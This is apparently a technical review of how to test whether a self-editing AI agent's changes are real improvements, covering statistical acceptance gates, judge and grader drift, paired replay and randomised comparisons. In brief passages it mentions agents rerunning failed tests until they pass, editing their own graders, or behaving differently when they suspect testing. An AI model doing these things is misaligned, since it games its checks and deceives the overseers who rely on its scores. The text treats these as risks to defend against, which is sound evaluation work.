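With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Over an endless series of tests, the shares add up to δ. The chance that at least one test fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most 5% for the whole run. With at least 95% probability, then, every accepted edit is a real improvement, provided that the target and the scoring rule stay the same.

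However, later edits need much stronger evidence. If PACE used this schedule with its usual bets, the first edit would need 10 straight wins, the tenth would need 19 and the hundredth would need 31. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a modest improvement that wins 55% of comparisons, using up to 512 observations and small, fixed bets. Their test would accept the improvement 28.7% of the time at the 0.05 level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level required for the tenth edit. With that much data, no test that meets the tenth edit's level could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

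Their main simulation used a numerical integration program with one adjustable setting, the number of intervals. They knew the exact accuracy of every setting on 36 functions, so they could identify every false commit. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. A gate that accepted any change scoring higher on eight sampled tasks made at least one false commit in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and reached a final accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the first gate, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change at the 0.05 level, without a shared budget, also produced no false commits and used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

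In a second set of simulations, the shared budget did reduce the share of runs with at least one false commit, from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the false commits it prevented were of edits with no effect, and the stricter gate led to lower final performance because it rejected more good edits. Run-wide control makes most sense when a single bad edit would do serious damage or be hard to undo.

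Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in two rounds. In each round, they chose a candidate using one set of images and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate confirmation set. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the selection images and 11.9 on the confirmation images, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the selection images but lost 0.02 on the confirmation images, so the gate rejected it. The 0.43-point gain probably came from selection. The revised paper no longer counts several earlier training results as certified improvements, because the published statistical bounds didn't support them.

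*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding system that includes a gate based on this budget. Sengupta left the gate out of the main coding experiments because it took too long to run, so those results don't show how well the gate works.

### TRUST: limiting the share of bad acceptances

A developer may be willing to accept a few bad edits if most of the accepted ones are sound. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, present a gate called TRUST that limits the false evolution rate:

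false evolution rate = average over runs of (unacceptable edits accepted / all edits accepted)

A run that accepts no edits counts as zero in the false evolution rate. An edit is unacceptable if it lowers true performance by at least ε, the tolerated loss. The experiments set ε to 10 percentage points and the limit on the false evolution rate to 30%. These settings are loose enough to permit a run in which every accepted edit lowers true performance by nine points.

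TRUST also bets on each comparison, and it lowers the threshold for accepting an edit after each acceptance. With an error budget of 0.30 over 30 rounds and no other adjustment, the first edit must reach a wealth of 100. The threshold falls to 50 after one acceptance and to 33 after two. Each acceptance allows more risk because the limit applies to the share of bad edits among those accepted. A language model can also assign more of the budget to edits that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its guesses are poor.

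The correction for reused data is the most distinctive part. TRUST draws its test tasks from a fixed pool, so later rounds meet tasks whose earlier results may have shaped the candidate. The gate rescales each difference in score, D, which lies between −1 and 1, to Y = (1 + D)/2. A loss of exactly 10 points then corresponds to an average Y of 0.45. For each task the gate multiplies its wealth by

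1 + η(Y − u)/u, where u = 0.45 + ζβ

Here η is the fraction of wealth at stake, ζ is the probability that the next task drawn was used in an earlier test, and β is the allowance for reuse. The experiments set β to 0.01, so u is 0.46 when every task is a repeat, which corresponds to a loss of 8 points instead of 10. In effect, the gate requires the candidate to do two points better on repeated tasks.

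The guarantee depends on the assumption that this allowance is large enough. An edit that truly lowers performance by 10 points or more must show an average drop of at least 8 points on tasks from earlier rounds. Nothing in the procedure checks this, and Gao and colleagues say they have no method for finding the right β from data. The LiveMath shortcut raised scores by tens of points, so an edit that introduced a similar shortcut and did harm elsewhere could easily violate the assumption.

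Gao and colleagues compared gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models. Each of the six combinations had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 examples for the gates and 300 held-out examples for the final measurement. For this comparison they counted every accepted edit that failed to improve the held-out score, a stricter standard than the one in the guarantee. The averages across the six combinations were:

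| Gate | Accepted edits that did not improve | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.11% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |

TRUST's 2.78% comes from two of its 30 runs. PACE accepted even fewer bad edits, but TRUST gained more in all six combinations because it accepted more of the good ones. The greedy gate's final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, and it finished ahead of TRUST in two combinations, even though nearly half the edits it accepted were bad. But those bad edits made its progress less steady. Its largest drop during a run averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

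The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three edits in total across all the runs. This may be partly because of the tests Gao and colleagues chose, since the revised Statistical Gödel Machine can use betting tests that need less evidence. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for a Hoeffding test, which makes few assumptions about the scores, a candidate would need an observed gain of more than 19 points on 200 tasks to pass even the first test.

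The researchers also varied β on one of the six combinations. The share of bad acceptances was 23% without the correction, 10% with a β of 0.01 and zero with a β of 0.03. A β of 0.01 gave the highest final gain, 11.6 points compared with 11.0 without the correction, but five runs are too few to show that such a small difference is real.

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Another way to handle reuse is to control when the agent sees each result. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with agents that analyse randomised experiments. The agents look for background variables, such as a customer's past purchases, that make the estimated effect of a treatment more precise. If an agent sees the estimate after each of many analyses of the same outcomes, it can end up with an analysis that makes a useless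 treatment look effective.

In one study, 11 language models analyzed data from experiments in which the treatment had no effect, with ten rounds to refine their analysis. A valid method would find a significant effect about 5% of the time. When the models reused the same outcomes as feedback, they reported a significant effect 11.1% of the time.

A rule called Lock Before Reveal lowered the false-positive rate to 6.8%. It divides the data into batches, and the agent must fix its analysis of a batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. Each batch's outcomes then count as evidence once and can guide only the analysis of later batches. The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, had a false-positive rate of 7.5%, so search probably doesn't explain why the rate under the rule stayed above 5%.

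The order of events was essential. When the researchers took the analyses developed under the rule, reran them on all the data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

He et al. did not test self-edits, but the same timing rule could apply to a gate. The agent would finish an edit, the gate would score it on new tasks, and the results could then guide later edits. The rule avoids guessing an allowance such as β, but it needs a steady supply of new tasks. Live use provides these tasks, although someone still has to run both versions on them and grade the work.

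### What a fair bet requires

All the betting gates assume that, whatever has happened so far, a useless edit has no advantage on the next task. This assumption can fail when outcomes are linked. Suppose the incumbent runs in the morning, while a website that all the tasks need is down, and the candidate runs in the afternoon. The candidate may win eight tasks in a row because of that one outage. If each version was equally likely to run during the outage, the chance of those eight wins is one in two, compared with one in 256 for eight independent fair bets. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes the general point that a betting test can fail when outcomes depend on one another, even if each has the right success rate on its own.

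The gate must also count every result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* warns that no test based only on the reported data can work if someone has removed early failures or reported the best of several batches. An agent creates much the same problem if it reruns a failed test until the test passes and records only the last attempt.

Self-editing agents are especially likely to violate these assumptions because they may produce their own test data and even their own graders. Sengupta points out that when a theorem's conditions are broken, its conclusion may still be true but is no longer guaranteed. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the grader, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget where the candidate can't change them, and say that no budget can compensate for contaminated data or a changed grader.

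A small change in grading can make the test accept an edit that does nothing. Suppose the gate compares a candidate with the incumbent's stored results, and the grader has since become more lenient, so that it now passes one task in ten that it used to fail. If both versions give identical answers, every task that isn't a tie will count as a win for the candidate, and PACE would accept the edit after about 80 tasks.

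## When the evaluator changes along with the agent

An agent's score depends on the grader (the logic that marks its work) and the test harness (the software that sets the tasks, supplies the tools and records the results). If either changes between the incumbent's test and the candidate's, the scores can differ even if the edit had no effect. E-values and similar measures of hidden confounding don't help here, because they rely on the recorded scores being correct.

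Evaluator drift often comes from routine maintenance, such as a new version of the grading model, a reworded rubric or a larger test machine. It can also come from mixed-up feedback records or from an edit that alters the agent's own grader.

### New judges and stricter rubrics

Many evaluators use a language model as a judge, and developers replace it when a newer version comes out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of several judges gave the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, so developers can't assume that a newer judge is stricter. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each.

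For the three openly available judges (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral), the new version replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals that the old one ranked in the top 30%. Some of this turnover is random, since a judge also picks a somewhat different set when it scores the same proposals twice. The version change added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Essay grading shows the same instability. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation with human scores, a common check on judges, can miss such a shift because it doesn't measure how harsh a judge is overall. The judges' correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Four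 of the five version changes did alter a measure of agreement that also counts how far apart the scores are.

Changing a judge's prompt can shift its scores more than changing its model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. Its average scores for summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the criterion. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash with the prompt unchanged raised them by only 0.03 to 0.07.

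### Hardware limits and repaired tests

Changes to the test machine affect what an agent can do, as well as how its work is scored. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of resource limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. For comparison, AHE's total gain on that benchmark was 7.3 points.

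Under the strictest limits, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on success. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that need more memory. On one statistics task, some models tried to install a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch. An edit that leads an agent to install the packages could therefore improve its results on a machine with plenty of memory but worsen them on a smaller one.

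The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of differences below 3 points on such benchmarks unless the test setups match.

Repairs to a benchmark can reverse which of two scaffolds scores higher. The release notes for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) list fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine of these tasks relied on outside material that had changed since the benchmark was created, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that after the fixes, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in the Claude Code scaffold, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in the Terminus 2 scaffold. This turned a 4.9-point lead for Terminus 2 into a 6.3-point lead for Claude Code.

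### Re-scoring stored outputs

The main remedy for a changed grader is to store the incumbent's outputs and score them again with the new grader. In an invented case, separate from the earlier one, both versions attempt the same tasks. The incumbent's outputs score 40% under the old grader, and the candidate's score 54% under the new one. When the evaluator re-scores the incumbent's stored outputs with the new grader, they get 47%. The 14-point gain then splits in two:

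54 − 40 = (54 − 47) + (47 − 40)

The first bracket compares the two versions under the same grader, so its 7 points may be a real improvement. The other 7 points are grader drift, because the outputs being scored did not change.

Re-scoring works only if the change did not affect the outputs. Terminal-Bench now builds this distinction into its version numbers. If the first digit changes, because of new tasks, prompts or resource limits, developers must run their agents again. If the second changes, because of a corrected grader, they can regrade old outputs. If the third changes, because of documentation or other small repairs, they can keep their old scores.

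The evaluator also has to save enough from each run to grade it again. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome of its work. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, so regrading that task requires a record of the database. When the answer is just text, saving the text is enough. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of switches between commercial models, comes with a complete archive of responses, so other researchers can re-score them without querying models that may have changed.

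### When the new grader favours one version

Splitting the gain this way assumes that the grader's change treats both versions' outputs alike. An evaluator that still has the old grader can check by using it to score the candidate's outputs too. Two possible results are:

| | Old grader | New grader | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's outputs | 40% | 47% | 7 points |
| Candidate's outputs, if the change treats both alike | 47% | 54% | 7 points |
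| Candidate's outputs, if the new grader favours their style | 40% | 54% | 14 points |

If the edit only made the agent's answers longer, and the new judge gives long answers higher scores, then the bottom row applies and the edit accounts for none of the gain in quality. An evaluator that re-scored only the incumbent's outputs would still attribute 7 points to the edit.

Judges differ in how they respond to style. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers in a set of 419 comparisons. Their measure of bias towards longer answers was 0.55 for the weakest judge, a small Qwen3 model, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Replacing the small judge with a MiniMax one would therefore remove much of the advantage of a wordy version of an agent.

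Changing the judge can also shift scores by different amounts depending on the quality of the work. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of Zhang and Yang's proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If an edit moved an agent's work from the weakest group to the strongest, the measured gain would be about 1.23 standard deviations larger under Gemma 4 than under Gemma 3. Subtracting the same amount from every score can't correct for this.

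The larger gain might still be the more accurate one, since Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from deliberately flawed ones much more clearly than Gemma 3 did. Scoring the agent's outputs from before and after the edit with both graders shows whether the graders disagree about the edit, but deciding which grader is right requires outside evidence. If both graders are biased towards long answers, they may agree and both be wrong.

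### Anchors, human labels and frozen graders

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs that the evaluator re-scores from time to time. Since the outputs stay the same, a shift in their average score beyond ordinary randomness must come from the evaluator. In Sunkavalli's study, re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest change took about 100.

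Continuous monitoring requires more scoring. Li simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after the first 300, and compared the judge's scores on anchors with human labels. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five items, a betting test detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on a set of assistant responses, and typically took about 500 items. This schedule increases the judge's scoring by a fifth. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, the test detected the switch in only four runs.

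With too few anchors, a developer can also mistake a change in the judge for a decline in the agent. When Li simulated a sudden drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the sparse schedule produced this error in 48 of 60 runs. The dense schedule produced it in no runs on that dataset and in 5 of 60 runs on summaries.

Anchors measure drift only on outputs that resemble them. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors but 0.73 stricter on the wider pool, so subtracting the anchor shift would have left much of the drift uncorrected. A self-edit may also produce a style of answer that no existing anchor has, in which case the evaluator should add some of the candidate's outputs to the anchor set and score them with both graders.

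Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a developer adopts a new judge. If most scores fall on one value, the developer should not use the new judge. If the ranking has changed by more than ordinary randomness, the developer should re-score everything or keep the old judge. A numerical correction is enough only when the whole scale has moved. Zhang and Yang set the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, although the audit gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of judges.

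Human labels help decide which grader is right. Sunkavalli calibrated the judges with human-scored essays, which reduced a false decline of 133 points to almost nothing. Between 30 and 100 essays were enough for most of the possible correction, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays after calibration.

Comparing two versions with human labels alone takes many more labels. With 100 labelled outputs from each version in the invented case, the standard error of the difference is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 7 points, which is as large as the gain itself. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 800 labels per version. Human labellers also disagree with one another. On one set of technical answers that Yang and colleagues used, human agreement was only 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

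The remaining option is to freeze the grader and use it for both versions. This avoids drift as long as the grader stays available, but a company that rents its grader from a provider can't guarantee that. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when its provider restricted it as an old model.

A frozen grader can also become less suitable as agents change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on the answers of today's models have trouble with the answers of later ones. Freezing also preserves mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. A developer can keep the frozen grader for comparisons over time and use a corrected one alongside it, but must then score everything twice.

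### Tracing a failure to its cause

An evaluator's mistakes do further damage when an agent learns from them. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for food delivery that retrains its model on its own failures. An outside model inspects the conversations without information about which version of the agent produced them, and a separate reviewer checks its findings.

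For each confirmed failure, CARE saves the full conversation, the results of the agent's actions, the agent's instructions and tools with their recent changes, and the version of the judge. Where possible, it then replays the failure while changing one component at a time: the model, the instructions or the tools. If the model is at fault, the failure can become training data. If the judge was wrong, the developers recalibrate it and discard the label. A timeout or a missing file produces no label. When the replays can't isolate a cause, CARE records the failure as having an unknown cause or several causes.

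Re-scoring can also mislead when the saved instructions are out of date. If the company changes its refund policy, a grader that applies the new policy will mark down an old conversation in which the agent correctly followed the old one. CARE therefore judges each production failure by the policy in force at the time, and tests new candidates on simulated cases built from the latest policy. A fair comparison with the incumbent would rerun both versions with the new instructions.

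Over five rounds of retraining, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97% in CARE's offline inspections. Success in simulated cases, which depends partly on whether actions such as refunds took place, rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. The two tests measure different things, so the difference between their results is not evidence that the inspections drifted, but the test that showed the larger improvement also relies more on a language model's judgement. Jiang and colleagues did not test how much either result depended on the judge records and replays.

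*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when feedback reaches the wrong record. Its benchmark tests agents that write reusable skills from past attempts, across three learning methods, two language models and six sets of tasks. In one condition, feedback arrived out of order, so the learner sometimes received one attempt's record with another attempt's result. The records and results were all genuine, and the final tests used fixed scoring rules that the learner couldn't change.

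Learning raised the average score by 4.8 points with correct feedback but by only 1.7 with mismatched feedback, and the gain almost disappeared in three of the six combinations of method and model. Mismatches could do harm even when only some records were wrong. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the researchers counted mismatches for two methods and found them in only 15% and 21% of the learner's inputs. The method with 15% scored 89.2% with the mismatches and 88.3% with correct feedback, so a small share of mismatches doesn't always do harm.

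In that experiment the scoring stayed sound, but the agent learned the wrong lessons. The same fault in a gate's records would distort the comparison between versions. If the true success rates are 40% and 54%, and a fifth of each version's results are recorded under the other, the recorded rates become 42.8% and 51.2%, and the measured gain shrinks from 14 points to 8.4. Matching each result to its attempt by a unique identifier, instead of by order of arrival, prevents this.

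### Edits that reach the evaluator

A self-editing agent may also change its own evaluator, deliberately or by accident. For example, if the agent and the grader share a software library, an edit meant to improve the agent can change how the grader reads the agent's results. Access controls reduce this risk. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark in which agents optimise the systems that train and run AI models, keeps its trusted evaluation code and reference files outside the environment that the agent can modify. This protects the grader, but an agent that suspects it is being tested may still behave differently.

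If an agent's edit has already changed the evaluator, the developer can use a clean copy of the grader to re-score the stored outputs from both versions of the agent. This works only if the agent couldn't have altered those outputs. Otherwise, the developer has to run both versions again.

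## Comparing old and new versions under controlled conditions

An evaluator can run copies of an agent's old and new versions on the same tasks, at the same time and with the same grader. A difference in their scores then can't be due to a different task mix or a changed grader, and repeated runs reduce the role of chance. Using separate copies also avoids two problems that can arise when a medical trial gives each patient two treatments in turn: the illness may change in between, or the first drug may still be working when the second begins.

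### Paired replay

Paired replay means running an agent's current version and its proposed replacement on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) built this test into an agent that edits its own weights. The agent is a 27-billion-parameter language model that does simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Many of its replies reached a 512-token limit before they included an action, which wasted the step.

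Between periods of work, the agent looks for problems in its own records, makes a small change to its weights, and tests the changed version against the unchanged one on the same practice tasks and random seeds. The software reports any difference within two standard errors as noise. Before keeping a change, the agent tests both versions on 256 tasks that it couldn't use in earlier tests.

Over four sessions, the agent kept one edit. In the last session, it withdrew another that did well on the practice tasks but not on the reserved ones. Fan and colleagues then ran the original and edited agents 48 times on each task in a separate set. The edit it had kept raised the success rate from 41.6% to 45.2% (the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.9 to 5.2 points). Wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5% of all steps, so the edit might help less with a higher token limit, which would probably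 reduce the original agent's wasted steps.

Pairing also reduces noise, because a hard task lowers both versions' scores:

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

Suppose both versions have a 95% chance of solving each task in one half of the task pool and a 5% chance of solving each task in the other half. If each version runs on its own random sample of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is 2.2 percentage points. If both run on the same 1,000 tasks, it is 1.0. With chances of 75% and 25% instead, using the same tasks lowers the standard error only to 1.9, because more of the variation comes from randomness between runs of the same task, which sharing tasks doesn't remove.

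Pairing doesn't easily show which tasks an edit harmed. In Fan and colleagues' test, 11.9% of the paired runs went from success to failure, but the edit didn't necessarily harm 11.9% of the tasks. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills, gives an example in which both versions solve every task half the time. If the runs are independent, a quarter of the pairs still go from success to failure. With three runs per version, the new version scores lower on about 34% of tasks even though it is no worse at any of them, and adding more tasks doesn't correct this. Zhang recommends calculating a confidence interval for each task and counting a task as harmed only when the new version is clearly worse.

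An edit can also change how well an agent makes later edits. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a same-start comparison, in which an earlier and a later version each try to improve the same starting material. One such test, of a system called AIDE², compared an agent that the system had discovered with one that people had designed. After three runs each, they finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result the system's developers called inconclusive.

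Rerunning old evaluations can check a past decision too. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) repeated 1,929 evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, using the code the agents had originally written. On the first machine they used, 23 recorded verdicts differed from all six reruns, but the same agent version still ranked first. It had solved 100 of 200 tasks, compared with 87 for the runner-up. The reruns kept the search history fixed, so they don't show whether a different verdict early on would have led the system to make different edits.

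### Randomness after a change

Two runs of the same agent can diverge even from the same starting point. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, copied software-repair runs partway through and continued some copies with the same model and others with a different one. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random choice, copies that kept the same model diverged from the original run 90% to 96% of the time for a small model and about half the time for a larger one.

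A self-edit needs to be compared with a fresh run of the old version, especially if the developer retests only the tasks the agent failed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and fails 50 of them. An edit that does nothing will appear to fix about 25 of those failures. The old version would also solve about 25 if rerun on the same 50 tasks, which would show that the edit didn't cause the improvement.

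*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to handle this randomness when looking for the step that caused a failure. The method keeps the steps before a chosen one, has the agent choose that step again, and runs the task to the end many times. This gives a distribution of outcomes and a confidence interval for the change in the failure rate.

However, rerunning an early step also reruns every later one. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides to give an improper refund, and sends a confirmation, and that it makes this mistake 30% of the time. Rerunning the decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Rerunning the lookup does the same, even though the lookup was harmless, because the agent then decides again. Rerunning only the confirmation leaves the failure rate at 100%. Shah therefore identifies the cause as the latest step whose effect on the failure rate has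 a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision. With too few reruns, noise can hide that step's effect, and the rule may pick an earlier step.

The method also uses Shapley values, which divide credit among joint causes. In a synthetic test where a failure required two bad steps, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame, close to the correct equal split. Shah tested the method on synthetic cases with known answers and used simulated tools in the demonstrations. The method attributes outcomes to steps within a run, not to self-edits, but the same caution applies to self-edits because an edit that changes an early step also changes the random choices that follow. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence of an edit's effect.

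### Reverting an edit

Reverting an edit means removing it to see whether performance falls again. On live tasks, this helps rule out a steady trend. If tasks were gradually getting easier or the grader more lenient, scores should keep rising after the edit is removed. A sudden change that coincides with the reversion could still be mistaken for its effect.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan to turn off an agent's memory reminders for 14 days and compare the results with the previous 14. The main outcome is how often the agent starts to rebuild something that already exists. The software still records when it would have shown a reminder, so rates can be compared even if the workload changes. Under the plan, the memory counts as helpful if at least two such incidents occur without reminders and fewer occur with them, at a similar workload. This is a low bar, because if the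 reminders did nothing and exactly two incidents occurred across both periods, both would fall in the period without reminders a quarter of the time.

Reverting an edit measures its effect on the current agent, which may have changed since the edit was made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the result of removing a component holds only for the configuration tested. Reverting the edit may also leave behind notes or files it produced. Restoring a complete earlier copy of the agent removes them, but also discards everything else the agent has learned since.

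### Withholding an edit at random

Randomly assigning each live task to the old or new version balances the mix of tasks on average, including differences in difficulty that nobody has measured. If one grader scores both versions over the same period, any drift in the grading usually affects both alike. Sampling noise remains, so a test with success rates near 50% needs about 1,600 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points.

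Some edits act only at certain moments. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a design that tosses a coin at each eligible moment during a run to decide whether to intervene, so it needs no replay. This design would suit the advice on merge conflicts in Bob's study of its own lessons. The software could wait until a conflict occurs before tossing a coin to decide whether to give the advice, so all the sessions compared would contain a conflict.

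Random withholding can also test many edits at once. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew 12 random subsets of an agent's written skills and ran 15 development tasks with each subset, for 180 runs in all. Each skill had a 40% chance of being included in a subset. A skill's estimated effect on a task is the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it. Each estimate compares about five runs with about seven, so its standard error can be as large as 0.29.

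Averages over tasks are more precise, but sometimes still not precise enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. One skill, a rule for checking playback in Spotify, had an average effect of −0.067 across the 15 development tasks, which Wang and colleagues describe as consistent harm. Even if the errors on those tasks were independent, the standard error of that average could be as large as 0.075, so the evidence of harm is weak.

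### Alternating versions over time

Choosing the version for each task by coin toss doesn't work well if the edit affects something all tasks share, such as a common memory. The developer can instead alternate versions, for example week by week.

Suppose tasks get easier over time, adding one point a week to either version's score. If the weekly runs go old, new, old, new, the new version runs one week later on average and gets a false gain of one point. If they go old, new, new, old, the average dates match and the trend cancels out. Randomising the order within each pair of weeks also protects, on average, against less regular changes in the tasks or the grader.

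Tasks from the same week share conditions, so the number of weeks matters more than the number of tasks. If the edit has no effect, the new version will do better in all of six randomised pairs of weeks about once in 64 trials. Effects can carry over from one week to the next, so the developer may have to ignore results from the first days after each switch.

### Several edits at once

The effects of several edits may not add up, as AHE's components showed. In an invented case, the success rates are:

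| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40% | 44% |
| With A | 46% | 54% |

Edit A alone adds 6 points and edit B alone adds 4, but together they add 14. The extra 4 points come from the combination. Shapley averaging splits the total between the edits by averaging what each one adds over every possible order. A adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 8. B adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 6.

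The split doesn't predict what happens if the developer removes an edit. Removing A from the complete agent would lower the success rate by 10 points, not 8. The split also doesn't show how the edits interact. The credits would still be 8 and 6 if the edits didn't interact at all, with A alone scoring 48%, B alone 46% and both 54%. They would also be 8 and 6 if A alone did nothing, B alone lowered the score to 38%, and both together scored 54%. The developer should therefore report all four success rates along with the credits.

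The number of combinations grows quickly, from 32 for five edits to 1,024 for ten. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on questions that require several facts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a self-review step had a Shapley value of +0.004, on a score from 0 to 1. But adding that step to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repeats. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, although that comparison comes from a single run. For larger sets of edits, *DAAF* (2026) estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

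A component's credit also depends on what replaces it in the comparison. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing the coding agent from a team had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64, depending on how the team was organised. Improving that agent's prompt had a value of only 0.02 to 0.03. A self-edit's credit will likewise depend on whether the developer restores the old text or deletes the component.

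A combined test must also contain the same edits as the separate tests. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) optimised four parts of an agent's prompt. Optimising each part alone produced gains that added up to 16.4 points, but optimising all four together gained only 1.5. The joint search divided its 64 trial runs among the four parts, which left too few for any edit to pass. The final prompt was identical to the original, so its 1.5-point lead, about two tasks out of 134, was noise. The smaller gain is therefore not evidence that the edits cancelled one another out.

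### AgentX and unexplained gains

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that develops recommendation software for the video app Kuaishou. The system changes the instructions of only one of its component agents at a time, which avoids some of the difficulty with joint edits. It runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and keeps the change only if the score rises by more than a set threshold and the change passes a safety check.

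In one five-round run, the replay score for the agent that proposes ideas rose from 75% to 98%. The system draws new tasks and writes a new scoring rubric in each round, so the rise may partly reflect easier tasks or more generous scoring. The comparisons within each round are better evidence, although a language model does the scoring.

AgentX has a stricter rule for the recommendation models it develops. Before an experiment, an agent must state how a change should work and which signals in the training logs would confirm it. If those signals don't appear, AgentX doesn't record a gain, even if the score rises.

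In one case, a measure of ranking accuracy rose by 0.0003 after a new component was added. The logs showed that the component's output had stayed near zero throughout training because its starting values had effectively disabled it, so AgentX didn't record the gain. After a one-line fix, the measure rose by 0.0022 and the expected signals appeared.

The rule stops the system from crediting a mechanism that never operated. But it can also reject a real improvement that works for a different reason, and confirming that a mechanism operated doesn't prove that it caused the whole gain. AgentX therefore requires evidence from at least two independent runs before it reuses a lesson. The rule applies to recommendation models, not to the agents' own instructions, but a developer could apply it to self-edits too.

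### Memory, cost and real consequences

If an agent has memory, each version being compared needs its own copy of it. If the edit changes how the agent learns, the developer also has to compare whole sequences of tasks. Ten sequences of 100 tasks are then closer to ten independent observations than to 1,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing a memory system with two alternatives, using no memory and using the raw records of earlier work. If the raw records help just as much, rewriting them as lessons adds little.

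These comparisons can take a lot of computing time. The session in which Fan and colleagues' agent found its one successful edit took 7.7 hours on a single graphics processor, and the agent kept no edits from the other three sessions. The sequential tests described above can end a comparison early, but they still require running both versions.

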